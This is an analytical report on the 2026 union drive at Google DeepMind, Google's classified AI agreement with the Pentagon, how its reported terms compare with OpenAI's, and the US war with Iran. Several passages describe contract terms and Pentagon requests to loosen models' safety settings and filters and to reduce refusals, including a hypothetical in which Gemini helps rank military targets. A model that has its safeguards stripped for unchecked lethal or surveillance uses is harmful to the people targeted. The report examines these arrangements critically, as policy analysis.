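# The Pentagon deal, the Iran war and the Anthropic dispute as reasons for the DeepMind union drive

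## The April 2026 vote and the worker's three reasons

In April 2026, trade union members at Google DeepMind in London voted to seek union recognition. Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and develops the Gemini models. At the time, the press was reporting that Google was close to a deal with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). One worker told the Guardian that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner", citing the US war with Iran and the administration's feud with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

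The deal was for work on classified networks. On these closed government systems, the supplier sees little or nothing of what the government does with its model. The deal's "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic had refused a contract of that kind. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a formal finding that a supplier endangers defence systems.

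### The unions and what recognition means

Anyone employed in Britain may join a union, but the employer does not have to deal with it. An employer that recognises a union accepts that it bargains for a defined group of staff, the "bargaining unit", which includes both members and non-members. Employers can agree to this voluntarily. If one refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition under a 1992 Act. A bargaining unit may be small. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025) in another case concerns the permanent, non-managerial staff of a single Apple shop in Cambridge. At DeepMind, the unions want to bargain for about 1,000 people tied to the London office.

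The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union are making the request jointly. The CWU has its roots in the postal and telephone services, and its technology branch, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), organises the DeepMind members who voted. Unite is a large union with members in many industries.

The two unions had already campaigned together among Google's UK staff over employment issues unrelated to military work. In *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, Unite traced that campaign to the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and complaints about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. The accompanying *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, hosted by Unite, asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. In November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee published *CAC Outcome* (2025), its decisions on an application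 by the two unions concerning Google UK Limited. In May 2026 a DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

### When the vote took place

Nobody has published the exact date of the vote. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* put it in the month before the CWU's letter to management, when Google was reportedly preparing to sign its agreement with the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* put it in April. Both articles drew on the Guardian, which had interviewed unnamed DeepMind employees. Google signed the agreement on 27 April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies to run their AI on classified networks. On 5 May the CWU wrote to Google's UK managing director asking for recognition of both unions.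 Alliance News, in *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), reported that the letter gave management ten working days to agree before the organisers turned to the legal procedure.

In a press release of 20 May, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union (CWU) placed the 98% vote "earlier this month", which would mean May rather than April. The union most likely dated the vote by the day it made the result public. Reuters, in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), used almost the same phrase on the same day to date the announcement, reporting that the unions had said earlier that month that they had sent a letter following a vote.

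The dates also suggest that the vote took place in April. A vote held wholly in May would have had to fit between Friday 1 May and the letter of Tuesday 5 May, with a weekend and a bank holiday in between. Google had already signed the deal by then, so reports that one was approaching could hardly have prompted anyone to vote. A ballot that opened in late April and closed in the first days of May would fit both accounts, but no source describes one, though nothing published rules it out.

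### Who voted

The widely reported figure of 98% is a share of CWU members at DeepMind, as Nolan and Computer Weekly, in *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, both reported. These people already belonged to the union and were voting on whether it should seek recognition. Much of the press coverage did not make this distinction. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) said "the UK staff" voted, which suggests a poll of the whole workforce.

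Google disputed this, and its spokesperson told Nolan that "at this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize". The two accounts can both be true because they refer to different votes. In April, union members decided what their union should do, in what Reuters called an "employee-organised vote". Nolan confirmed that there had been no poll of everyone in the bargaining unit, members or not. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) still described that poll as upcoming on 1 December 2026 and put the electorate at 1,200. Google's statement was therefore accurate about the workforce, but a reader without this context would have taken it to mean that nobody had voted on anything.

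The 98% is thus weak evidence about opinion at DeepMind. People who have joined a union usually want their employer to recognise it, so near-unanimity among them doesn't show what the rest of the office thinks. The figure's value as evidence also depends on how many members there were and how many of them voted. The unions published neither number, though the Communication Workers Union gave the size of the London workforce along with the percentage. There were still no membership figures in November, when the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting.

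Journalists filled the gap loosely:

- Middle East Eye, in *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*, wrote that "hundreds" had voted.
- AInauten, in *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern*, an aggregator's summary of other coverage, had "several hundred".
- The New Arab, in *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026), wrote that "scores" of employees had sent the letter of 5 May. That cannot serve as a count of voters, since by Computer Weekly's account the letter's author was a CWU official, John Chadfield.
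- A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork, in *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, claimed only "a significant number" of members.

The only figure with an identifiable origin is a year older than the vote. *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (Reuters, April 2025) cited a Financial Times report that about 300 London staff had been seeking to join the CWU. If all 300 joined and voted, 98% would be 294 people, a little under 30% of a unit of 1,000. But 40 votes out of 41 also rounds to 98%. "Hundreds" is plausible given the 2025 report, but it is still a guess.

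### What the worker said

The Guardian published the three reasons, and other outlets repeated them with small changes. Gizmodo attributed them to a single DeepMind worker, who told the Guardian that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner" and cited the Iran war and the administration's feud with Anthropic as evidence. Engadget quoted another phrase, "capricious Iran war", but wrote that "the workers" voted and that "they" cited the war and the feud. TechBriefly's *DeepMind workers form union after Google signs Pentagon AI* (2026) also attributed the reasons to multiple workers, but said they considered the US government irresponsible, rather than the Pentagon specifically.

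So the traceable statement comes from a single anonymous person. These accounts directly quote only "capricious Iran war" and "not a responsible partner"; "feud" is the reporters' word, and may or may not have been the worker's. Gizmodo and Engadget present the third reason, the reports of an approaching deal, as the occasion for the vote, and the war and the feud as the worker's evidence about the Pentagon.

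The same worker also gave a more personal motive, and is quoted in Gizmodo as having joined the union out of concern about "AI being used to empower authoritarianism", through military or surveillance uses, "both foreign and domestic". This fear is wider than the complaint about the Pentagon, since it covers surveillance as well as war and would apply even to a government that fought no wars and treated its suppliers well. It may also connect the other reasons, because a war begun on a whim and the punishment of a company for setting limits could both look like signs of a government that accepts few restraints. The worker does not make that link in the quoted words, though. Months later Steinhorn interviewed a union member who had joined because of AI's usefulness to authoritarian regimes, including the United States. Both speakers are anonymous, so they may be the same person.

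Other DeepMind employees who spoke in the same week argued differently. One told Computer Weekly that Google's models were already helping Israel in Gaza, and mentioned harm to Iranians only at the end, as something else that had to stop. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork argued that if Google's rival Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Google could refuse too. The worker quoted in the Guardian used the same dispute to judge the Pentagon. Someone could accept either inference and reject the other, so another member who cited Anthropic may not have shared the Guardian worker's view.

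### The statement as an argument

Written out in full, with the missing steps supplied, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The United States has waged a capricious war on Iran.
2. The Trump administration has pursued a feud with Anthropic, a supplier that set limits on the use of its models.
3. *Unstated:* a body that behaves in these ways is not a responsible partner for a company that makes powerful AI.
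4. So the Pentagon is not a responsible partner.
5. Google is about to make the Pentagon its partner in classified work.
6. *Unstated:* Google's management will not refuse or restrain the deal unless staff press it to, and a union would let them press harder than they otherwise could.
7. So the staff need a union.

The first two premises are about the United States and its administration, but the conclusion in step 4 is about one department. Since presidents decide on wars and the Pentagon fights them, a defender of the deal could say that a capricious decision to go to war doesn't count against the department that had to carry it out, or against the officials who buy its software. The worker could answer that Google would be supplying the whole chain of command, including the people at the top, and that a model on a classified network would be used in whatever war they chose. That answer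 depends on how closely the department's conduct followed the administration's, which is a factual question in both cases.

"Capricious" describes how a government makes decisions, and a capricious decision can still be legal. The complaint therefore applies directly to a contract that allows "any lawful use", because the supplier has to rely on the customer's judgement within the law. Engadget reported that Google and the other companies had no right to "control or veto" the government's decisions. The Pentagon's character would matter less if the contract itself settled what the Pentagon could do.

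Step 6, the move from distrust to a union, needs the most support, because a person who accepted step 4 could instead resign, sign a letter or ask for other work. The worker justified it briefly, calling unionising "the traditional route for workers to organize and have a say". Another DeepMind researcher gave Nolan a fuller argument. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone operations, several resigned, and Google abandoned the contract. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened their bargaining power. The researcher hoped a union could restore it through a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board.

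Semafor noted that UK law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, which would leave military contracts outside the bargaining. Step 6 therefore fails if staff need a formal right to negotiate over customers. The objection is weaker against the researcher's version, in which employees' leverage had never been "very direct" and had worked by making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. On that view, a union helps if it makes protest larger, safer or longer-lasting, regardless of what the law requires Google to discuss.

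### What could have moved the voters

Only facts that were public before the members voted could have influenced them. Later events, including the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May and everything Google said in reply to the letter, can still show whether the worker's judgement of the Pentagon proved correct. Because the day of the vote is unknown, events in the last days of April may have come before or after it, so the signing on 27 April is the safest cutoff.

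Passing this test shows only that a fact could have influenced voters. The members voted on recognition, and nobody has published a survey of their reasons. Interest in a union at DeepMind was at least a year old by then, as the Reuters report of April 2025 shows, so the three reasons cannot explain how the drive began, though they may explain why it came to a vote when it did.

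## Google's agreement to supply AI for classified military work

Google was already a Pentagon supplier when DeepMind's union members voted. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. The news site The Intercept later sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, lead seminars on "responsible AI" and join tabletop exercises.

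By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on its classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was negotiating with all three companies and insisted on "all lawful purposes" as the standard for both classified and unclassified work. For unclassified work, they had already agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the deal, cited a Pentagon memo of 9 January that gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms.

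Talks with Google went on through March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was then introducing Gemini agents for routine work on unclassified networks. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) quoted him on the next step, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". Turner quoted a New York Times report from the same month in which some Pentagon officials worried that Google might back out under pressure from its staff, as it had in 2018.

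The Guardian's worker most likely had in mind Woo (2026), *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal*, which the technology news site The Information published on 16 April. Kachwala (2026), *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports*, summarised it for Reuters. Two people with direct knowledge of the talks said the agreement would cover all lawful uses, and that Google had proposed extra contract language to keep its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lacked appropriate human control. A DeepMind employee who followed the news in mid-April therefore knew what the Pentagon wanted and that Google was asking for limits, but not whether Google would get them.

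Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing contract. On the same day, more than 560 employees published an open letter against any such deal. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported, also that day, that the Pentagon was adding two newer Gemini models to its AI portal. The Information first reported the signing and details of the terms on 28 April. The union members may already have voted by then.

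The Pentagon made its own announcement on Friday 1 May. Some reports count seven companies and others eight, because the list grew during the day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the morning press release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then included xAI) and the start-up Reflection. A few hours later, Michael's office posted on X that Oracle had joined. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven, from the first list. The release now online, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight.

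The announced "agreements" were also at different stages. Martin wrote that the Pentagon signed with all seven on the Friday, but Google had signed four days earlier. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details. The announcement cleared all eight for networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. It gave no start dates or prices.

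### The reported terms

Nobody has published the amended contract, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted that its full details are classified. Most of what outsiders know about the wording comes from The Information's report of 28 April, which cited one unnamed person. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* stressed that the central phrase, "any lawful government purpose", came from that single source. Other people have since confirmed some but not all of the terms.

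More than one source now supports the report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose." The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that an official in Michael's office confirmed the "lawful use" language, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who gave the same account. The Pentagon's announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight companies.

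The clause doesn't list permitted or forbidden uses. It excludes only what the law forbids at the time, which is less than many people assume. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that US authorities may buy commercial data about Americans from brokers and run it through an AI system. In practice that can amount to mass surveillance, even though the Fourth Amendment and several statutes seem to rule it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is illegal, and on a classified network few other people will ever know the question came up.

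Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* gives the fullest version of the agreement's "should not" sentence. In that version, Google's system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". A parenthesis after the word "weapons" adds "including target selection". The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* reports that people familiar with the terms confirmed the "not intended for" wording. Shorter quotations in other outlets omit the words in parentheses, which no second source has confirmed.

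Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, whereas "shall not" would have. The sentence may be weaker still, because its last phrase could apply only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the contract would not rule out mass surveillance of Americans that was properly supervised.

The sentence is also weaker than the language Google reportedly requested on 16 April, which was meant to *prevent* these uses. Either the Pentagon bargained the wording down or Google's proposal was never as firm as the summary suggested. No one involved has said which, so the sentence is poor evidence about the Pentagon in particular.

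The contract "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to wording quoted by Transformer. The Financial Times' sources confirmed the substance of this clause. The clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google could in principle object to an unlawful one, but only if it found out about it.

**Safety settings.** Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This is the most thinly sourced of the five terms. Axios attributed it to The Information, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* included it without citing a separate source. The term matters because commercial models refuse some requests as a result of their training, and separate filters block others. Bullock read it as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something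 lawful. It is unknown whether Google must also retrain a model to refuse less often.

The agreement includes **API access**, which means the Pentagon's software can send requests to a model and receive its answers through an application programming interface. Google confirmed this to the Washington Examiner, saying it was providing access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under industry-standard terms. That suggests the Pentagon is using roughly the same Gemini that businesses use, not a model built for war. The statement leaves open where else the model might run.

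### A target list under these terms

Classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An analyst at a military headquarters could plausibly give Gemini intelligence reports on forty sites and ask it to rank them as possible targets. An officer would review the ranking and approve or reject each site, and aircraft would then strike the approved ones.

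Under the purpose clause, the analyst's request falls within the contract unless the strikes would be illegal, because armed forces at war may lawfully attack military objectives and none of the reported terms excludes targeting. Google has no part in deciding whether the strikes are legal.

Whether the "should not" sentence applies depends on the unconfirmed parenthesis. Read narrowly, the sentence covers only weapons that pick their own targets, so it does not apply here, where a person orders each strike. Read more widely, it covers any selection of targets by AI, and this use would comply only if the officer's approval counts as "appropriate human oversight and control".

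None of the reported terms defines "appropriate" or names anyone to settle disagreements about it. The closest standard is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires weapon systems to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what level is appropriate, which suggests that she didn't think the directive settled the question. Under Google's reported terms, an officer could spend an hour checking each of forty targets against the original reports or approve them all in two minutes, and either would comply if the Pentagon thought so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision. Axios quoted the group as saying that with less time the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function".

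Gemini might refuse the request, as consumer models sometimes do. The public version of ChatGPT turned down a similar request from The Intercept. If Gemini refused, the Pentagon could invoke the safety-settings term and Google would have to help. Google would probably learn something only at this point in the example, because a request to relax a filter would reveal the kind of task, though not the sites on the list.

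The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the employees' letter argued that Google cannot monitor its AI on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Google might run some of the servers, but that wouldn't by itself give it permission to read what passes through them. Anthropic had a model on classified networks before any of its rivals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the model in a strike on the first day of the Iran war.

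If Google somehow learned of the strikes and objected, it could not block them, because it gave up any veto over lawful operations. If Bullock is right about "should not", it also could not easily claim a breach of contract. It could complain in private or decline to renew the contract, as it did with Project Maven in 2018. No published account mentions a right to withdraw early. The officer is the only safeguard in this example, and the Pentagon decides how careful the officer has to be.

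### How OpenAI's terms compare

Axios called Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that it looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. OpenAI signed on 27 February and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", but the terms surrounding that phrase differ from Google's.

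OpenAI's terms differ most clearly from Google's on surveillance. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced added wording that rules out any intentional use of its system to spy on Americans at home, including through data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it. If the wording is in force, it closes a gap that Google's terms leave open, at least for deliberate surveillance. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

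Google's and OpenAI's terms on weapons differ less than the coverage suggests. Under OpenAI's contract, its system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy and could therefore change it. OpenAI anticipated this objection, stating that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen it. Even so, OpenAI's clause would permit the ranking in the target list example, as Google's does, because an officer approves every strike and the model directs nothing independently.

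OpenAI claims to have kept the ability to monitor how its models are used and to refuse requests, while Google reportedly has neither ability. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety systems, runs its own software to detect misuse, keeps security-cleared staff involved, deploys only through the cloud, and may terminate the contract if the government breaks it. With those powers, OpenAI might notice the analyst's request, and its model might keep refusing it.

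In September 2026 that claim became harder to assess. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a version of the OpenAI contract that called for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document showed that OpenAI and the government agreed on 6 February to an expanded contract with the same version number. OpenAI replied that the clause came from a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the final agreement did not contain it. The Pentagon also denied that any active contract with OpenAI included the phrase.

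However, a Justice Department lawyer who first confirmed that the document was the executed contract withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually told The Intercept that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed papers, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. In the classified amendment of 27 February, the passage under the same heading and a whole section called "System Oversight" are blacked out. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the safeguards OpenAI advertises are in its contract.

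Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed a contract for models that would rarely refuse. This makes it more believable that Google also agreed to a duty to adjust safety settings for the Pentagon, though only one source reports it. The proposal also supports the worker's judgement more directly than the "any lawful use" clause does, because it shows that the Pentagon was trying to remove a safeguard inside the product. But the worker could not have known about the proposal in April.

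The comparison relies on a leaked description of Google's contract and extracts that OpenAI chose to publish from its own. Bullock made a similar point to Nolan, noting that OpenAI had released only a small part of its agreement and that other clauses might undercut the assurances in it. Google's terms are probably weaker, most clearly on surveillance, but outsiders can't tell how much weaker without seeing the unpublished text.

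### Google's defence

Google has defended the deal mostly through Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs. In a memo to staff on 28 April, which the Financial Times quoted, Walker wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days". He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He agreed that AI was "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance or for use with autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and said Google's approach was in line with that of other major AI laboratories.

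Walker also pointed to earlier classified work on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. The company's public statement gave a similar list, adding logistics, fleet maintenance and the protection of critical infrastructure. Much of what an army does is of this kind, and Gemini may well be used mostly for such work. But the reported contract does not limit the Pentagon to these uses, so a critic could accept all of them and still fear that Gemini will help draw up target lists.

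The reference to commercial models is somewhat more reassuring. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded to Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run aboard something like a drone. That makes the most alarming use, Gemini flying a weapon, unlikely for now. The researcher also worried that general-purpose models had not been evaluated for military work, and that contracts like this would set the pattern for later, more capable systems.

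Walker also argued that governments can already get open-source AI and run it on their own systems for national security. If so, Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of targeting. Rival suppliers strengthen this argument, since OpenAI and xAI had signed before Google and five more companies appeared in the 1 May announcement. If Google had refused, it might have lost the business without changing anything about the war. It might also have been treated as Anthropic was when it turned down similar terms.

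The availability of other suppliers is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that a refusal would have protected the people on the target list. But repeating a weak clause in eight contracts doesn't make it easier to enforce. Having more suppliers may even make enforcement harder, because a customer with several interchangeable models can ignore the objections of any one maker. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Warren cited reports that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. If those reports are right, each company that signed added to the pressure on the one that had refused. If OpenAI's surveillance wording is real, the terms also differed somewhat across the industry.

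Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was running it when Google signed the agreement. He became DeepMind's chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His best-known statements on military work date from 2025, after Google removed its weapons pledge from its AI principles but before it signed the agreement. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that "our values and our intent has not changed". He explained that language models had become widely available and democratic values were under threat, so Google had a duty to help where it could. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he trusted Google's committees and senior staff to think through difficult cases. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said the test was whether the benefits "substantially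 outweigh the risk of harm".

At an all-staff meeting in January 2026, he said that Google was "leaning more" into national security work and that he was "very comfortable" with its approach, according to Claw Times's summary of Business Insider's reporting. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice-president for global affairs, said at the same meeting that Google had a "robust process" for weighing each partnership against its principles.

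For a translation tool or a cyber-defence project, the reviewers can list who gains, who might suffer and how likely each outcome is. If a contract allows any lawful use, they cannot know what the customer will do, and Turner, for one, objected that Google could not balance benefits and harms it would never learn about. The reviewers could have assessed the Pentagon itself and asked whether it was likely to use such freedom well, which was the worker's question. Google has not published an answer to it.

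Google did turn down one piece of military work that winter. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice, although it had got through the first round. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from records Bloomberg had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson, quoted in BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, said it wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective".

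Google's withdrawal from the contest, while it was negotiating the classified deal, is its best evidence that its reviews can stop a project. But the review worked because the contest had a stated aim that reviewers could examine before Google built anything. If the Pentagon later used Gemini on a classified network to help plan a drone attack, nobody would have to submit the plan to Google. Google also never publicly gave ethics as its reason for withdrawing, so outsiders cannot hold it to the same decision next time.

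The Pentagon has argued that private companies should not have the final say over military operations, a point Google mostly did not take up. Pentagon officials have also said that they do not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or use fully autonomous weapons. Some of the deal's critics partly agree about corporate control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept it was worrying that corporations had the power to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". Missile manufacturers do not approve each launch, and it would be odd for an army's software supplier to have more control over it than voters do.

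If that is right, the lack of a veto is not a scandal, and Congress and the courts are responsible for enforcement. They need information and rules to do it, but in 2026 there was little sign that lawmakers could see what the Pentagon was doing or were willing to restrict it. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. Axios found in the week of the signing that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. The argument from democracy therefore supports the "any lawful use" clause only to the extent that lawmakers can monitor the Pentagon's use of AI and are willing to limit it.

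### What has come out since

Most public information about the Pentagon's use of commercial AI concerns unclassified work. By 1 May, more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened the previous December, and had sent it tens of millions of prompts. The Pentagon said the platform had cut many tasks "from months to days". The usage totals cover every model on the platform and do not show what people asked for or how good the answers were.

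On 6 July Warren gave Hegseth until 20 July to provide the full text of all eight agreements and to say whether their terms differed and whether the department uses AI at any stage of choosing targets. According to The Intercept, the New York Times in August described fully autonomous drones already in use. The Intercept mentioned NVIDIA chips aboard the drones but no Google model.

As of December 2026, no public account had linked Gemini to a particular classified operation. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon has used it harmlessly, because secrecy would also hide harmful use. The Intercept's documents on Google cover the 2025 contract and contain no section on oversight of the system. This proves little about the later deal, because the government had still not handed over the classified amendment in September. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

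## The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI signed its classified contract with the Pentagon and two months before Google signed its own. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and US allies in the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers pass through to leave the Persian Gulf.

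President Trump announced the war in an eight-minute video, and CTV News published a full transcript. He said the objective was to defend Americans by "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime". In early March he expected the fighting to last four to five weeks but was prepared "to go far longer", according to The War Horse, a news site about the military.

The heavy bombing lasted 38 days. A two-week ceasefire began on 7 April, Washington time. Pakistan then hosted the first face-to-face talks between the United States and Iran in 47 years, which ended without a breakthrough (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026). The United States began a naval blockade of Iran, and on 21 April it extended the ceasefire indefinitely. DeepMind's union members probably voted after The Information's report of 16 April, so the vote would have been during the ceasefire, with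 the blockade in force and no peace agreement.

The truce did not last. By 7 May the United States had started and then paused an operation to escort ships through Hormuz, according to ABC News' *4 phases of the Iran war* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war in June but were exchanging strikes again by the end of the month. By August, two major diplomatic efforts had each produced only a pause, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled and that both sides were still carrying out strikes, though far fewer than in March. The American blockade continued, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. The war has killed thousands of people, including, by the count in Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict*, at least 21 American service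 members.

### What "capricious" could mean

No outlet reported what the worker meant by "capricious". The worker may have meant that the government kept changing its reasons for the war, that it started and stopped fighting without warning, or that one man took the country to war without the authority to do so.

The administration denied that its aims had changed. On 1 April it published 32 dated statements by officials as proof, in The White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026). Some of them, set beside Trump's speech of 28 February, name these aims:

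| Speaker and date | Missiles | Navy | Armed groups abroad | Nuclear weapons | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 28 February | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hegseth, 10 March | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leavitt (press secretary), 10 March | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Leavitt, 30 March | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rubio (secretary of state), 30 March | yes | yes | no | as the purpose of the other aims | yes |

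The stated aims varied slightly. Rubio said that Trump had laid out the destruction of Iran's air force as an aim on the first night, but Trump's speech that night did not mention it. Small differences like this appear whenever several people summarise a plan from memory. The American military's stated targets remained much the same throughout March.

The reasons for going to war changed more. Trump spoke of imminent threats in February, but on 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's chief lawyer, wrote in a memo that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces the memo. Trump had also told Iranians to "take over your government" once the bombing ended, and two days later Vice President Vance called the regime's fate "incidental" to the main objective.

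The president also did not explain what would count as the end of the war. In a televised address on the evening of 1 April, he promised to finish quickly but listed no military objectives and did not specify what he wanted from Tehran, according to Defense One's *Once again, Trump declines to describe desired end-state to his Iran war* (2026). He did return to the nuclear threat, saying that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme "at a totally different location", according to VOA's *Trump Gives Operation Epic Fury Update*. The charge of shifting reasons is therefore fair when applied to the war's justification and intended outcome, but mostly unfair when applied to its targets.

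The way the war began was the best evidence available in April of abrupt changes in conduct. Omani mediators said shortly before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. Rubinstein maintained that the United States had resumed fighting only after repeated negotiations failed. An attack a few days before a planned meeting is hard to present as a last resort, although governments do sometimes schedule talks they no longer believe in.

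Once it began, the war ran fairly close to Trump's forecast, since 38 days is only slightly more than five weeks. Most of the shifts between truce and attack came after the union vote, and Iran caused some of them. In late June, for instance, American forces struck after Washington accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship in the strait. The word "capricious" fits 2026 as a whole better than it fits the war up to April, when the worker could judge only its opening and one ceasefire.

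### Authority for the war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have used force without asking it. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to try to limit this. The law requires a president who starts military action to notify Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless lawmakers approve an extension, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*.

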